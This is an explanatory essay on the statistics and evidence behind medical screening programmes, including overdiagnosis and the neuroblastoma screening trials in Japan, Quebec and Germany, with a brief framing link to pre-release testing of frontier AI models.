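# When imperfect tests do net harm: the medical screening controversies and what they imply for testing frontier AI before release

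## What screening is and how its errors are counted

Screening means testing people without symptoms to find a disease, or its precursor, early enough to change the outcome. Health services screen newborns for inherited disorders, people with diabetes for eye damage, and healthy adults for cancers of the breast, cervix, bowel, prostate and lung. Some of these programmes have cut deaths. Others led healthy people into surgery or chemotherapy and saved nobody. Often their tests did find real disease, yet still left the people who took them worse off.

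WHO's *Screening programmes* (2020) explains that early detection improves the outcome for only some of the people who correctly test positive. Others would have done equally well if a doctor had found the disease later, or will die of it whenever treatment starts. Some have a disease that would never have harmed them (overdiagnosis), so they can get complications from treatment but no benefit. Most people who are screened don't have the disease, so more people are exposed to the harms of screening than can benefit from it. The guide's preface quotes a textbook by Raffle and Gray: "All screening programmes do harm." They add that some also do good, and that some of those do more good than harm at a reasonable cost.

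Companies and government institutes now run comparable tests on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They test each model before release to learn whether it could, for example, help someone attack networks or build a weapon. They too must act on imperfect results about dangers that may be rare, so it matters to them why some medical programmes were useful and others harmful.

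### The test and the programme around it

A mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is a screening test when a health service offers it to every woman between 50 and 70, and a diagnostic test when a doctor orders it because a patient has found a lump. AFMC's *Screening*, a chapter from the public health primer of Canada's medical faculties, distinguishes the two by risk. Symptoms have already raised the odds that a patient is ill, whereas a person who comes for screening has roughly the same odds as anyone else of that age and sex. Screening therefore only separates people who need further examination from those who probably don't, and a positive result is not enough for a diagnosis.

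That further examination, the work-up, is one step in a programme. Staff must list the eligible people, invite and test them, refer those with positive results, establish who is ill, treat and follow up those patients, and record everyone's outcomes. Even a good test does little good if one of these steps is missing. A clinic that offers excellent mammograms but has no surgeon, for example, will worry many women without curing them. This is also why WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) advises countries where patients commonly arrive with late-stage cancer to put early diagnosis first, meaning faster recognition and treatment of people who already have symptoms. In Ukraine, where one in four breast cancers was found too late to cure, a comparison of the two strategies favoured early diagnosis as the quickest way to reduce deaths.

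### Four numbers and a worked example

On most tests the results of healthy and ill people overlap, so any cut-off will misclassify some people. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Lowering the cut-off flags more of the ill but also more of the healthy, and raising it flags fewer of both. Some programmes choose a sensitive cut-off and rely on a second, more specific test to identify the false positives. That's reasonable, but the second test may itself be dangerous. Colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel, occasionally perforates the bowel.

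A person with a positive result will want to know how likely they are to have the disease. This probability is the *positive predictive value*, the share of positive results that are correct. It depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity as well as on *prevalence*, the share of the tested population that has the disease.

Take 10,000 people, of whom 0.5% have the disease, and a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

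| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 45 | 498 | 543 |
| Negative result | 5 | 9,452 | 9,457 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The test finds 45 of the 50 cases, which sounds good, and raises about 498 false alarms, because 5% of 9,950 healthy people is a far larger number than 90% of 50 ill ones. Only 45 of the 543 positive results are right, or about 8%. The general formula is:

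positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If you give the same test to a population in which 5% have the disease, about 49% of positives are correct. At a prevalence of 0.05%, fewer than 1% are, even though the test hasn't changed. Better sensitivity hardly helps when a disease is rare. Even if the test caught all 50 cases, about 91% of its positives would still be wrong. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% helps far more, because it cuts false alarms to about 100, which raises the predictive value to 31%.

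In the example, 99.95% of negative results are correct, but 99.5% of the people screened did not have the disease in the first place. A negative result lowers a person's risk from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,900. Five people who have the disease test negative, and WHO warns that people with a negative result may ignore important symptoms later.

### Why survival after diagnosis misleads

Counting errors shows how well a test sorts people, but not whether anyone lives longer because of it. Five-year survival, the statistic people most often use to judge that, is a bad guide. It is the share of diagnosed patients who are still alive five years after diagnosis. In a 2007 advertisement for his US presidential campaign, Rudy Giuliani put his chance of surviving prostate cancer at 82% in the United States and 44% in England. Gigerenzer and Wegwarth (2013), in *Five year survival rates can mislead*,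 point out that the death rate from prostate cancer was about the same in the two countries. The survival rates differed because American men had more screening tests.

One reason is *lead-time bias*. *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a group of patients who are diagnosed with cancer at 67, after symptoms appear, and die at 70. Their five-year survival is 0%. If screening had found their cancer at 60 but treatment had achieved nothing, they would still have died at 70, yet their five-year survival would have been 100%, because survival is counted from diagnosis. They would have known about their cancer for seven more years without living any longer.

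*Length bias* arises because slow-growing tumours stay detectable for longer before causing symptoms, so screening is more likely to find them. Suppose that 100 slow and 100 fast cancers become detectable every year, and that a slow one takes four years to cause symptoms and a fast one takes one year. On any given day there are 400 slow tumours and 100 fast ones to find, so 80% of the tumours that a round of screening can detect are slow, although only half of all cases are. Suppose also that 90% of patients with slow tumours and 30% of those with fast ones live for five years after diagnosis, whatever doctors do. Five-year survival will then be 78% among patients found by screening, against 60% among all patients, even though screening has saved nobody. The difference arises because screening finds more of the patients who were going to do well anyway. *The screening mammography paradox*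 treats overdiagnosis as the extreme case, in which a tumour grows so slowly that it would never have killed the patient.

Neither bias affects mortality, because deaths are counted from a fixed date and divided by the number of people in the whole group, ill or well. The date of diagnosis makes no difference. Gigerenzer and Wegwarth cite an analysis of the 20 most common solid tumours over 50 years, in which changes in survival and changes in mortality had a correlation of zero.

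Survival figures mislead doctors too. Wegwarth and colleagues showed 412 American primary care physicians two imaginary screening tests. The first raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, and the second reduced cancer deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people. The researchers took both sets of figures from prostate cancer but disguised the disease. Of the physicians, 69% said they would "definitely recommend" the first test and 23% the second, although only the second came with evidence that it saved lives. These were answers to a questionnaire, and the doctors may act differently with real patients. Official targets also rely on survival figures. England's long-term cancer plan aimed for 55,000 more people a year to survive at least five years after diagnosis, but *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* objects that earlier detection lengthens survival even when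 it delays no deaths.

### What a screening trial compares

A fair comparison requires counting deaths in the whole group, but it also requires that the screened and unscreened groups be alike to begin with. People who accept an invitation to screening usually differ from people who ignore it.

The European Randomised Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer shows how large the difference can be. The trial offered men a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level prostate tumours can raise. *Prostate Cancer Mortality in Men not Attending a Population-based Screening Program* (Leenen, Mulder and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 20 years of follow-up. Of the 72,460 men invited, 12,401 never attended. Prostate cancer killed 1.4% of these never-attenders and 1.0% of the men who attended at least once. In a direct comparison of the two groups, the death rate among attenders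 looks 45% lower.

But in the control group, which received no invitation, the figure was 1.2%, so the men who never attended did worse than men who were never invited. Missing the trial's tests can hardly explain this, because the control group didn't have them either. Leenen and colleagues lack the data to establish a cause, but they point to earlier studies from the same trial, in which men who stayed away had less education and were more likely to smoke.

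The remedy is to randomise the invitation and count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including the people who never turned up. Trialists call this an intention-to-screen analysis. *Ten Important Considerations for Ovarian Cancer Screening* describes the same rule in several large ovarian trials, where each person stays in their original group whatever happens after randomisation. When the attenders and never-attenders of the European trial are counted together, 753 of 72,460 invited men died of prostate cancer (1.04%), against 1,105 of 88,920 controls (1.24%). On this crude count, which ignores differences between the centres, the invited men's death rate from prostate cancer was 16% lower, a much less impressive figure than 45% but a far more believable one.

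This fair comparison dilutes the measured effect of screening, because people who decline the invitation still count in the invited group. *Looking at randomized trials with the critical eyes of epidemiologists* describes how NordICC, a trial of colonoscopy in Norway, Poland and Sweden, drew people aged 55 to 64 from population registers and randomly invited one in three to a single examination. *Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality* (Kaminski, Kalager and Loberg, 2026) reports that after 13 years 1.46% of the 28,217 invited people had developed bowel cancer, against 1.80% of the 56,366 others. Only 42% of the invited people had attended, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's news report *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years*, so the other 58% could not have benefited from the examination.

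We can roughly correct for this dilution by assuming that the whole gap of 0.34 percentage points comes from the 42% who attended. Dividing 0.34 by 0.42 then gives a gap of about 0.8 points for full attendance. The investigators' own estimate is 0.80 points, or a 45% reduction, but it has a wide margin of error and assumes that the people who stayed away would have benefited as much as those who came. A health ministry that can send invitations but can't make anyone attend should use the diluted figure, while someone deciding whether to go will care more about the corrected one.

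Testing in the control group also dilutes a trial's measured effect. Suppose that taking a test halves a person's risk of death, from 10 in 1,000 to 5. If 40% of the invited group attend, that group will have 8 deaths per 1,000. If 20% of the controls get the same test from their own doctors, the control group will have 9. The investigators would then report an 11% reduction in deaths, compared with the 50% reduction among people who take the test.

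The problem was more serious in PLCO, a large American trial whose results seemed to count against PSA screening. Health questionnaires suggest that more than 80% of the control men had PSA tests too, according to *Reevaluating PSA Testing Rates in the PLCO Trial (2016)*. On the broadest reading of the answers, the controls took more tests than the men in the screening group, according to Targeted Oncology's *New analysis of screening data questions current USPSTF PSA recommendations*. Such a trial compares organised testing with ordinary American testing, so finding no difference is weak evidence that the test does nothing. Low attendance and testing among controls both push a result towards zero, so they can't explain a benefit when a trial does find one.

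### Relative and absolute risk

The 19% reduction in NordICC is a *relative risk reduction*, which is the fall from 1.80% to 1.46% divided by 1.80%. The *absolute risk reduction* is the fall itself, 0.34 percentage points. Both are correct, but they leave very different impressions. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* has a well-known example from mammography, where a 25% lower risk of dying of breast cancer means one fewer death among 1,000 women.

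The number of people a programme must invite to prevent one bad outcome is 1 divided by the absolute reduction in risk. For NordICC, it is 294 invitations per bowel cancer prevented. People usually want to know the *number invited per death prevented*, but this can't yet be estimated reliably from NordICC because the difference in bowel cancer deaths, 0.41% of those invited against 0.47% of the controls, could be due to chance. The crude counts from the European prostate trial give roughly 490 men invited per death prevented.

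Relative figures also leave out the starting risk, which affects how many people must be invited to prevent one case. If bowel cancer were a tenth as common and colonoscopy still prevented 19% of it, a health service would have to invite about 2,900 people to prevent one case. At the same attendance rate, about 1,200 of them would have the examination, compared with about 120 now, and each would face the same small risk of a perforated bowel.

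## How more information can leave people worse off

Some screening programmes have done more harm than good, even though a screening test only provides information and nobody is forced to act on it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal decision-maker. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Good's proof is valid, so the harmful programmes must violate at least one of its premises.

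### Good's theorem

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why we should bet using all our evidence when a probability based on only part of it also follows correctly from that part. For example, you could work out a horse's chances from its jockey's name alone or from everything you know about the race. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage reached similar answers before Good did.

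The proof is short. A doctor must choose between several actions, such as treating and not treating, without knowing which condition a patient has. Let P(Hᵢ) be the probability of condition i, P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) the probability of test result k in a patient with that condition, and uᵢⱼ the utility of action j for such a patient. Result k then contributes the following amount to the expected utility of action j:

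V(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) × uᵢⱼ

A doctor who decides without the test must pick one action for all patients, and can get at most maxⱼ Σₖ V(j, k). A doctor who waits for the result can pick the best action for each result, which gives Σₖ maxⱼ V(j, k). Waiting can't be worse, because she can ignore the result and do what she would have done without the test. Waiting is better if at least one result would change her decision.

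The gain is an average, calculated from the doctor's own probabilities. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that a free tip on a horse may still mislead the person who listens to it. The theorem shows only that, before hearing the tip, the person can expect to do better on average by listening.

### How screening violates the premises

Good's premise that the information is free rules out spending money or time, losing opportunities, and anything else the decision-maker minds. Screening tests take up people's time, sometimes hurt and occasionally injure. Knowledge itself can also leave someone worse off. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would choose a crime novel over a biography. If she first learns who the villain is, the novel is spoiled and she has to settle for the biography. A false alarm can have a similar effect on someone who felt well. *Quality‐adjusted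 life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening* (Groeneweg, van Ravesteyn and colleagues, 2025) models Norwegian breast screening and counts a small loss of quality of life for three years after each false positive.

The decision-maker must also draw the right conclusion from each result. In the first section's example, 8% of positive results were correct. A doctor who believes the figure is 90% may harm patients by treating them when he expects to help. Ahmed and Salow cite work by John Geanakoplos, who showed in 1989 that the theorem can fail for people who take a signal at face value, forget things or engage in wishful thinking. Even careful doctors, who can confirm by biopsy that a tumour is there, often don't know how likely it is that the tumour would ever have harmed the patient, and the value of treating it depends on that.

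Finally, the proof relies on being free to ignore a result. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers a cautious decision-maker who is unsure of the probabilities and judges each option by its lowest plausible expected value. Free information can make this person worse off if they have to act on it. Screening programmes come close to this situation. They refer everyone with a positive result for further tests, which often lead to more tests, and a patient who has been told she has cancer may find it very hard to leave it untreated.

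Good's theorem also assumes that one person gathers the evidence, acts on it and lives with the outcome. In screening, a health ministry chooses the test, a doctor responds to the result and the patient bears the consequences. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists several exceptions to the theorem, including Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 finding that information can reduce welfare because of how other people respond to it. For example, an insurer might raise someone's premium after a positive genetic test.

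### When a test is worth doing

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when a doctor should use an imperfect test that may itself do harm. Their answer depends on the probability, before testing, that the patient has the disease.

Suppose first that there is no test. Let p be the probability of disease, B the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average, compared with zero for doing nothing. The two are equal when

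p = H ÷ (B + H)

A doctor should treat a disease if its probability is above the action threshold, and not if it is below. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before they start chemotherapy.

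Now add a test with sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and a burden c for each person who takes it. The doctor has three options:

| Option | Average value per patient |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Test, and treat if positive | p × Se × B − (1 − p)(1 − Sp)H − c |
| Treat without testing | pB − (1 − p)H |

Setting the value of testing equal to zero and solving for p gives the *testing threshold*, below which the doctor should neither test nor treat:

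p = [(1 − Sp)H + c] ÷ [(1 − Sp)H + Se × B]

Setting the value of testing equal to that of treating without a test gives the *test-treatment threshold*, above which the doctor should treat straight away:

p = [Sp × H − c] ÷ [Sp × H + (1 − Se)B]

The test is worth doing only between these two probabilities. If treating an ill patient does nine times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm (B = 9, H = 1), a doctor without a test should treat at any probability of illness above 10%. If the test from the first section (90% sensitivity, 95% specificity) is free, she should use it between 0.6% and 51%. A patient who starts at 0.6% and tests positive ends up at 10%, where treatment breaks even. Below 0.6%, even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment, so the test can't improve the decision.

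If the test has a burden of 0.1, a tenth of the harm of an unnecessary treatment, the range shrinks to between 1.8% and 46%. The lower limit triples, while the upper one hardly changes. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) derives the same narrowing for any test that becomes more costly or harmful. The narrowing matters most for screening, because people without symptoms usually have a low probability of disease and so are close to the lower limit or below it. A burden that a doctor could disregard in a patient with a lump may make the same test harmful for the general public.

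### The net benefit of a programme

Pauker and Kassirer's B is an average over everyone who has the disease. In screening, this average hides the differences between the people whom early treatment helps, those for whom it changes nothing and those who are overdiagnosed, so we can write these groups out separately. For a programme that tests N people,

net benefit = N × [p × Se × (h × g − o × d) − (1 − p)(1 − Sp) × f − c]

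where h is the share of detected cases that screening helps and g is the gain to each, o is the share that is overdiagnosed and d is the loss to each, f is the loss from a false positive, and c is again the burden of the test.

In the first section's example, 10,000 people are tested and 0.5% of them have the disease. The test detects 45 cases and produces about 498 false positives. Suppose that 10% of the detected cases gain 100 units each from screening, and that 20% are overdiagnosed and lose 15 units each through needless treatment. Each false positive subtracts 0.5 units and each test subtracts 0.01. These values are illustrative. The table shows the total, followed by four variations that each change one input.

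| | Helped | Overdiagnosed | False positives | Tests | Net benefit (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | +450 | −135 | −248.75 | −100 | −34 |
| Specificity 98% | +450 | −135 | −99.5 | −100 | +116 |
| Prevalence 1% | +900 | −270 | −247.5 | −100 | +283 |
| Gentler treatment (5 units lost) | +450 | −45 | −248.75 | −100 | +56 |
| Sensitivity 100% | +500 | −150 | −248.75 | −100 | +1 |

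With the starting values, the programme does net harm even though it helps four or five people a great deal. A more specific test, a population at higher risk or a less harmful treatment would each make the programme worthwhile. If the test missed nobody, the programme would only just break even, because the test would also overdiagnose more people and raise just as many false alarms.

This calculation leaves out the harm from false reassurance. If any of the five people whose disease the test misses ignore their symptoms because they tested negative, the true figure is lower.

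The loss in the example is consistent with Good's theorem. The average detected case gains 7 units (10% of 100, minus 20% of 15). With B = 7, H = 0.5 and c = 0.01, the testing threshold is 0.55%, slightly above the prevalence of 0.5%. If the test had no burden, the programme would have a net benefit of about 66 units. So following up the positive results is worthwhile on average, and the programme does net harm only because of the burden of the test itself.

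Now suppose that screening helps only 5% of detected cases. The net benefit falls to about −259 units. An ideal decision-maker who had already run the tests would ignore the results and lose only the 100 units spent on testing. The programme loses the other 159 units by acting on the results.

Programmes can also choose how much evidence counts as a positive result. An appendix to the National Research Council's *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education* (2005) shows how the best cut-off depends on prevalence. In its example, finding a case early adds half a year of life, and a false positive subtracts 0.05 years. If 10% of people have the disease, the best cut-off gives the test a sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 83%. If only 1% have it, the best cut-off is much stricter, with a sensitivity of 42% and specificity of 99%.

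These figures show what happens when a clinic chooses its cut-off for high-risk patients and then tests everyone. Among 10,000 people with a prevalence of 1%, the looser cut-off finds 80 cases, which adds 40 years of life, but its 1,683 false positives take away 84. The stricter cut-off finds only 42 cases, which adds 21 years, and its 99 false positives take away 5. The looser cut-off therefore leads to a net loss of 44 years of life, while the stricter one leads to a net gain of 16, even though it misses more than half of the cases.

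### The objection that nobody can agree on the weights

These calculations all require putting a missed cancer, a needless operation and a few weeks of worry on one scale. Before the approach was used in medicine, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the same kind of formula in 1884 to score tornado forecasts, with a profit for each correct warning and a loss for each false one. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* objects that these profits and losses are unknown and impossible to measure in most applications, and commonly in medicine.

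Published values for how much a false-positive mammogram lowers quality of life differ widely. Groeneweg and colleagues assume a drop of 0.025 in the first month, on a scale where 1 is perfect health and 0 is death, and half as much afterwards. *Cost–effectiveness of risk-based breast cancer screening programme, China* assumes a loss of 25% and cites a review with estimates from 11% to 34%.

Observing doctors doesn't settle how likely a disease should be before treatment starts, either. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of finding this threshold for suspected tuberculosis. Calculations from the harms of the disease and of its treatment put it at about 2–3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. The calculated threshold implies that leaving an ill patient untreated is some 30 to 50 times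 as bad as treating a healthy one, whereas the doctors' answers imply a ratio of between 1 and 4. This may be because doctors feel worse about a death they cause by unnecessary treatment than about one they fail to prevent. They aren't obviously wrong to feel this way, and if they aren't wrong, the calculation has left something out.

A health service that decides whether to screen has to weigh the benefits against the harms, whether or not it writes the weights down. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. His threshold implies that he considers missing a cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if he has never thought about weights. For each person helped, the screening programme in the example tests 2,222 people, raises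 111 false alarms and overdiagnoses 2 people. A ministry that adopts or rejects the programme is deciding whether helping that one person justifies the testing, false alarms and overdiagnosis.

I think this reply is right insofar as someone has to choose, but it leaves open which weights they should use. They can try a range of weights and see whether the answer changes. If a programme comes out ahead on every weighting a reasonable person might hold, the disagreement doesn't matter. The −34 in the example is not robust in this way, since a modest change to any of several inputs makes it positive.

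Some disagreements about screening are about facts, even when they seem to be about how to weigh benefits against harms. Groeneweg and colleagues modelled 100,000 women in Norway's screening programme, which offers a mammogram every two years between the ages of 50 and 69. They measured the result in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health for less than a year in good health. An earlier Norwegian study had found a net loss, but Groeneweg and colleagues found a gain of 2,446 of these years on pessimistic assumptions about deaths prevented and overdiagnosis, and 7,444 on optimistic ones, or between 9 and 27 days per woman. The result depended most on the assumed reduction in breast cancer deaths, which trials can help estimate.

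Whether screening does net harm also depends on how many years of follow-up are counted. *Possible net harms of breast cancer screening* (Raftery and Chorozoglou, 2011) updated the calculations of the Forrest report, which had led to breast screening in the United Kingdom. According to the University of Southampton (2011), including false positives and unnecessary surgery cut the benefit by about half. The best estimates of net benefit were negative for up to eight years after screening and only slightly positive after ten, but larger by year 20. Women have the surgery soon after the test, while most of the deaths that screening prevents would have come years later.

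## Overdiagnosis: finding disease that would never have caused harm

In the previous section's hypothetical programme, 20% of detected cases were overdiagnosed. This share is hard to measure in a real programme because doctors can't tell which of their patients were overdiagnosed.

Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have caused harm. It happens when a tumour stops growing or disappears, or when it grows so slowly that the person dies of something else first. It differs from a false positive because the disease is real, so further tests such as a biopsy confirm it instead of ruling it out.

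Overtreatment, meaning treatment that brings no benefit, often follows overdiagnosis but can also occur without it. A patient with a dangerous cancer, for example, may get chemotherapy that adds nothing to the benefit of her surgery. A man with a harmless tumour is overdiagnosed but not overtreated if his doctor only monitors it. In early diagnosis, screening finds a tumour that would have caused symptoms later, whereas an overdiagnosed person would never have become a cancer patient without screening.

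Doctors can know whether a particular patient was overdiagnosed only if they leave the tumour alone and wait, perhaps until the patient dies. Surgeons usually remove the tumour, so nobody finds out what it would have done. If the patient is well ten years later, the operation may have worked or may never have been needed. Doctors do occasionally wait, and the National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)*, an American evidence summary, cites a study in which small tumours in infants shrank without treatment. But the doctors learned this only in hindsight, so researchers have to infer overdiagnosis by comparing groups.

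### How researchers estimate overdiagnosis

The ideal trial for measuring overdiagnosis would never screen its control group and would follow everyone until death. The screened group would have more diagnosed cancers at first, because screening finds some of them early. The control group would then catch up as its own tumours caused symptoms. Any excess that remained would be overdiagnosis.

A German study of screening for neuroblastoma, a rare cancer of nerve tissue in young children, came close to this design. Deutsches Kinderkrebsregister's *Das Modellprojekt zur Früherkennung des Neuroblastoms*, a report by the national childhood cancer registry, gives these rounded numbers of cases per 100,000 births:

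| Age at diagnosis | Screened children | Control area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second year of life (screening age) | 11.0 | 3.3 | +7.7 |
| Third to fifth year | 3.8 | 5.0 | −1.2 |
| Total | 14.7 | 8.3 | +6.5 |

The screened children had 7.7 extra cases at the screening age but only 1.2 fewer afterwards. By this count, 1.2 of the extra cases were detected early and the other 6.5 were overdiagnosed. If the researchers had stopped counting at the second birthday, they would have mistaken all 7.7 for overdiagnosis.

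The percentage depends on the denominator. The 6.5 cases are 59% of those diagnosed at the screening age, 44% of all cases among the screened children in the table, and 78% of the cases that occurred without screening. The first figure is useful to parents whose child has just had a positive biopsy, and the last to a hospital planning for extra patients. For breast screening, estimates of overdiagnosis range from less than 5% to around 50%, which *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* attributes to the lack of a uniform method.

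Without a trial, researchers can extend the trend in diagnoses from before screening began and compare it with the diagnoses recorded afterwards. They must then subtract the cancers that screening only found earlier. In Italian breast screening, this correction reduced the estimated excess of diagnoses from 36.2% to 4.6%, according to *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography after adjustment for lead time*.

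Such corrections rely on models of tumour growth. *Bias in excess-incidence methods for estimating over-diagnosis* (Oke, Nicholson and Stevens, 2018) uses a 1969 scheme in which a cancer is first undetectable, then detectable but symptomless, and finally causes symptoms. An overdiagnosed cancer never reaches the last stage. The modeller must assume how long the symptomless stage lasts in the other cancers. If the assumed time is too long, the model will count some overdiagnosed cancers as early diagnoses.

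Autopsies give a rough idea of how many harmless cancers there are to find. *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark* cites studies in which about 60% of men in their sixties had cancerous lesions in the prostate, although a man's lifetime risk of dying of prostate cancer is 3%. Screening would find some of these lesions, but autopsies can't show how many.

### Why Japan screened infants for neuroblastoma

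Most neuroblastomas release measurable substances into the urine, so parents only had to send in a sample. The potential benefit looked very large. According to the Deutsches Kinderkrebsregister, 97% of very young children with a small localised tumour survived, compared with 27% of children diagnosed after their first birthday with cancer that had already spread. Doctors reasoned that the second group must once have had small tumours too, which a test in infancy would have found.

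Kyoto began screening for neuroblastoma in 1973, and survival among the city's neuroblastoma patients then rose from 17.1% to 72.2% (Katanoda, 2016, *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*). *Mass screening for neuroblastoma in infants in Japan* (Sawada, Nakata and colleagues, 1984) reported on 281,939 infants tested at six months. Sixteen had neuroblastoma, of whom 15 were alive and one had died a month after surgery.

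Japan extended the programme to the whole country in 1985, without a controlled trial. In the first three years it found more than 337 cases, and 97% of these children were alive in 1990, according to Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening*. But survival was counted from diagnosis, and the figure included children whose tumours would have disappeared anyway. While New South Wales was planning its own programme, an Australian specialist reanalysed the early Japanese results, counting survival from birth instead, and found no advantage from screening. The state then dropped its plan.

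Population figures from Osaka also suggested a problem with the screening programme. The recorded rate of neuroblastoma in infants rose from 25.9 per million in the 1970s to 240.2 per million in 1991–94, according to *Neuroblastoma trends in Osaka, Japan, and Great Britain 1970-1994, in relation to screening*. Metastatic disease did not become rarer in older children, though it should have if the programme had been catching dangerous tumours early.

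### The Quebec and German studies

Quebec offered the urine test at three weeks and six months to all 476,603 children born there in the five years from May 1989. In *A population-based study of the usefulness of screening for neuroblastoma*, Woods, Tuchman and colleagues compared them with unscreened children in Ontario and Minnesota. Quebec had 118 cases of neuroblastoma, against 54.5 expected from American rates, while the two control areas together had about as many as expected. Advanced disease after the first birthday did not fall. Quebec had 22 such cases against 14.4 expected, an increase that could be due to chance.

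Deaths didn't fall either. After about eight years, Quebec's death rate from neuroblastoma was 1.11 times Ontario's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.92. So few children die of this cancer that even a study of this size couldn't rule out a reduction of about a third.

Screening found 43 tumours in Quebec, but there were about 63 more diagnoses than expected, so screening doesn't explain the whole excess. Parents and doctors may also have become more alert to neuroblastoma. Woods (2021) reports in *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* that the number of diagnoses took three years to return to normal after screening ended, which he calls a "halo effect".

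The test missed many of the dangerous tumours. Of the 52 Quebec children who fell ill after normal results, 49 had stored urine samples in which levels of the substances the test measures were too low to detect. According to Woods, who led the study, most tumours found by screening would disappear or respond to mild treatment. The missed tumours were much more likely to have genetic markers of aggressive disease. Some of these don't release the substances, some grow too fast to be caught by a test at a fixed age, and some resist treatment even when small.

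The German researchers tested children at about one year instead, hoping to catch more of the dangerous cases. Estève, Parker and colleagues (1995), in *Is neuroblastoma screening evaluation needed and feasible?*, had predicted from a model that later screening might overdiagnose fewer children, but that even two tests, at 12 and 18 months, would not cut deaths by much more than 25%. Schilling, Spix and colleagues (2002), in *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age*, offered the test in six German states and used the other ten as controls. About 1.48 million children took it.

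| Per 100,000 children | Screened | Control area |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 4 (metastatic) disease | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Deaths from neuroblastoma | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Schilling and colleagues estimate that screening overdiagnosed 7 in every 100,000 children (confidence interval 4.6 to 9.2), or roughly 100 of the 149 children whose tumours it found. Survival rates alone would have made the programme look beneficial. When the study appeared, 98% of those 149 children were alive, compared with 75% of the 55 whose tumours the test had missed.

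Berthold, Spix and colleagues published the final results in *Neuroblastoma Screening at 1 Year of Age* (2021), 20 years after the screening ended. Stage 4 disease had not become rarer. Woods gives the final mortality as 3.5 deaths per 100,000 births in the screening area and 3.8 in the control area, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Three of the 149 children died, all from complications of treatment, according to Science News' *No benefit from screening*. Nobody can know whether those three were among the overdiagnosed. Others had surgery or chemotherapy they didn't need, and another 1,604 children had false positives. The Quebec test was much more specific, and about half of its positive results were correct, compared with 8.5% in Germany. It still did not measurably reduce deaths, because reducing false positives does not reduce overdiagnosis.

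Overdiagnosis also made the German test look better than it was. The test appeared to find 70% of neuroblastomas, but that figure fell to 48% when the registry left out the overdiagnosed cases. Woods cites an estimate that the United States and Canada spared 9,200 children unnecessary treatment by studying screening before adopting it.

### Japan stops screening

After the Quebec and German results appeared in 2002, Japan's health ministry set up a committee, which in August 2003 recommended halting the testing. Most municipalities stopped within a year.

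Some Japanese researchers still think this was a mistake. Hisashige's *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan* (2014) studied 4.31 million children and found 15 neuroblastoma deaths per million by age six among screened children and 33 among unscreened children. He objects that the Quebec study used a less accurate laboratory method and that the German study compared mainly western states with mainly eastern ones.

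Hisashige's objection to the German study is weaker than it sounds, since the two areas had almost the same rates of metastatic disease and death before screening began. His own study compares families who accepted screening with families who did not, and the prostate trial in the first section showed how misleading such a comparison can be. Only 17 of the deaths he counted were among unscreened children. He considers bias unlikely because neuroblastoma has no established risk factors, but parents who skip a free test may also be slower to take a sick child to hospital. A Japanese study group with similar results wanted to check whether unscreened children also died more often of other causes. Katanoda reports that the ministry refused the group access to the death certificates.

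If screening had halved deaths, ending the programme should have raised them, but the National Cancer Institute describes a study of national figures up to 2014 that found no substantial change. *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma at 6 Months* (Ioka, Inoue and colleagues, 2016) reports 15 deaths in Osaka in 2000–2004 and 14 in 2005–2009. Better treatment could have hidden a small rise, though probably not a doubling.

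Some evidence points the other way. Yoneda, Tajiri and colleagues (2016), in *Incidence of stage IV neuroblastoma patients 2-5 years of age was increased*, found that metastatic disease at those ages more than tripled after screening stopped. They took the earlier and later cases from different registries, so more complete recording in the later one may explain some of the increase. Ioka and colleagues found no significant change in the proportion of older children with advanced disease.

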